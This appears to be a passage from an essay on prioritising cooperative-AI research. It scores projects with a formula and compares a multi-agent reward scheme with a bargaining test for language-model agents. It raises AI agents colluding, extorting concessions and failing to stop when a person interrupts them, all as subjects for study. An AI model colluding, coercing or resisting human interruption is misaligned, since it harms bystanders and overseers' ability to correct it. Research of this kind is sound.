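Differential development means favouring research that helps beneficial uses more than harmful ones. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano used a similar criterion for grants, asking for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. In cooperation research, the aim is to improve the abilities agents need for beneficial agreements more than those they need for collusion and coercion.

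Suppose a project improves beneficial cooperation by $b$ and harmful cooperation by $h$, and that each unit is worth $v_b$ and costs $v_h$ respectively. The project does good on balance if

$$b\,v_b > h\,v_h.$$

A project that adds three units of beneficial cooperation ($b = 3$) and two of harmful cooperation ($h = 2$) still does net harm if each harmful unit does twice as much harm as each beneficial unit does good.

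Few projects have an $h$ of zero. A test for collusion could help regulators catch a cartel, but sellers could use it to train agents that pass it. The order in which methods appear also matters, because a test is more useful if regulators have it before sellers learn to form sturdier cartels.

### Comparing two projects

A rough way to compare projects is to estimate

$$V = t\,(1-a)\,(R - M),$$

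where $R$ is how much severe harm the finding would prevent if it carried over to advanced systems, $M$ is how much it would cause through misuse, $t$ is the chance that it carries over, and $a$ is the chance that someone else would produce it in time anyway. The formula assumes that a finding that fails to carry over does neither good nor harm.

Researchers could develop a new reward scheme that raises the collective return in Cleanup, or a bargaining test for language-model agents. The test would put agents from different developers into disputes with private information and several defensible ideas of fairness, then record how often they fail to settle.

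The reward scheme has little relevance to war between rival systems, because rivals have no reason to install a scheme that makes their own agents easier to exploit. The bargaining test addresses a more likely cause of such a war, but it prevents harm only if developers act on the results.

The reward scheme would also have to work on systems very different from those it was designed for. The bargaining test uses the kind of system that companies deploy, but its results may depend on how the prompts are worded and will become outdated as new models appear. The test's design could remain useful after its results are outdated.

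Many MARL researchers already look for ways to raise the collective return, so if one of them did not find a particular scheme, another would probably find a similar one. Companies will test whether their agents get good deals, but each has less reason to measure breakdowns in cooperation that also hurt its rivals and the public.

Misuse is a bigger concern for the bargaining test, because a developer could train an agent on the test's disputes and make it better at extorting concessions. Keeping some scenarios private would reduce this risk, and counting bystanders' losses would make it harder to mistake collusion for success.

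The values below are guesses, in arbitrary units, that only show how the comparison works.

| Project | $R$ | $M$ | $t$ | $a$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scheme | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 0.06 |
| Bargaining test | 5 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |

By this formula, the bargaining test is 12.5 times as valuable as the reward scheme. With its other three values fixed, the test would lose its lead if $R$ fell below about 2.2, $M$ rose above about 4.8, $t$ fell below 4% or $a$ rose above 96%. The formula leaves out cost, and on these numbers the reward scheme would be the better use of money if it cost less than about a twelfth as much as the test. The formula also leaves out what the researchers learn, which was the main value Critch saw in MARL.

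Gridworld projects can do well by this standard if researchers use them to ask a different question. For example, an experiment could test whether agents rewarded for beating a rival remain spiteful after the reward changes. With $R = 4$, $M = 0.5$, $t = 30\%$ and $a = 30\%$, its value is about 0.74, nearly the same as the bargaining test's. The setting is as simple as Cleanup, but developers would learn from the results which kinds of training to avoid.

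### Questions that deserve more work

Studying whether spite persists would probably take fewer resources than studying the other promising questions. The question has little commercial value, and a standard measure such as the collective return would not reveal spite that appears only in a new game.

Unreliable commitments also score well as a research topic. Christoffersen and colleagues studied contracts that were always enforced, so an experiment with less reliable enforcement could show whether partly credible threats do more damage than threats nobody believes. Misuse is a moderate concern because the results could also help someone design credible threats.

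Researchers have done some work with small neural networks on bargaining between agents that have different ideas of fairness. The experiments on surrogate goals tested how language models respond to threats, but the agent could only give in or refuse. A fuller test would need agents from several developers and would have to let them make counter-offers, and no single developer is well placed to run it.

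The feedback people give on how an AI handles disputes is easier to study, and it could directly affect deployed models. Suppose overseers rate an AI negotiator highly for standing firm, even when the negotiation then collapses. Training on those ratings could teach the inflexible commitments that Clifton and colleagues want to avoid. Researchers could show people pairs of negotiations, one in which the agent makes a modest concession and settles and one in which it holds out and fails to reach a deal, and ask which they prefer. They could then check whether the preference changes when people learn that the other side's agent had the same training.

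Human correction of cooperating agents is harder to study because researchers need participants who interrupt the task on purpose. A study could count how often a whole team of agents stops when a person tells it to, including when every agent loses its reward by stopping.
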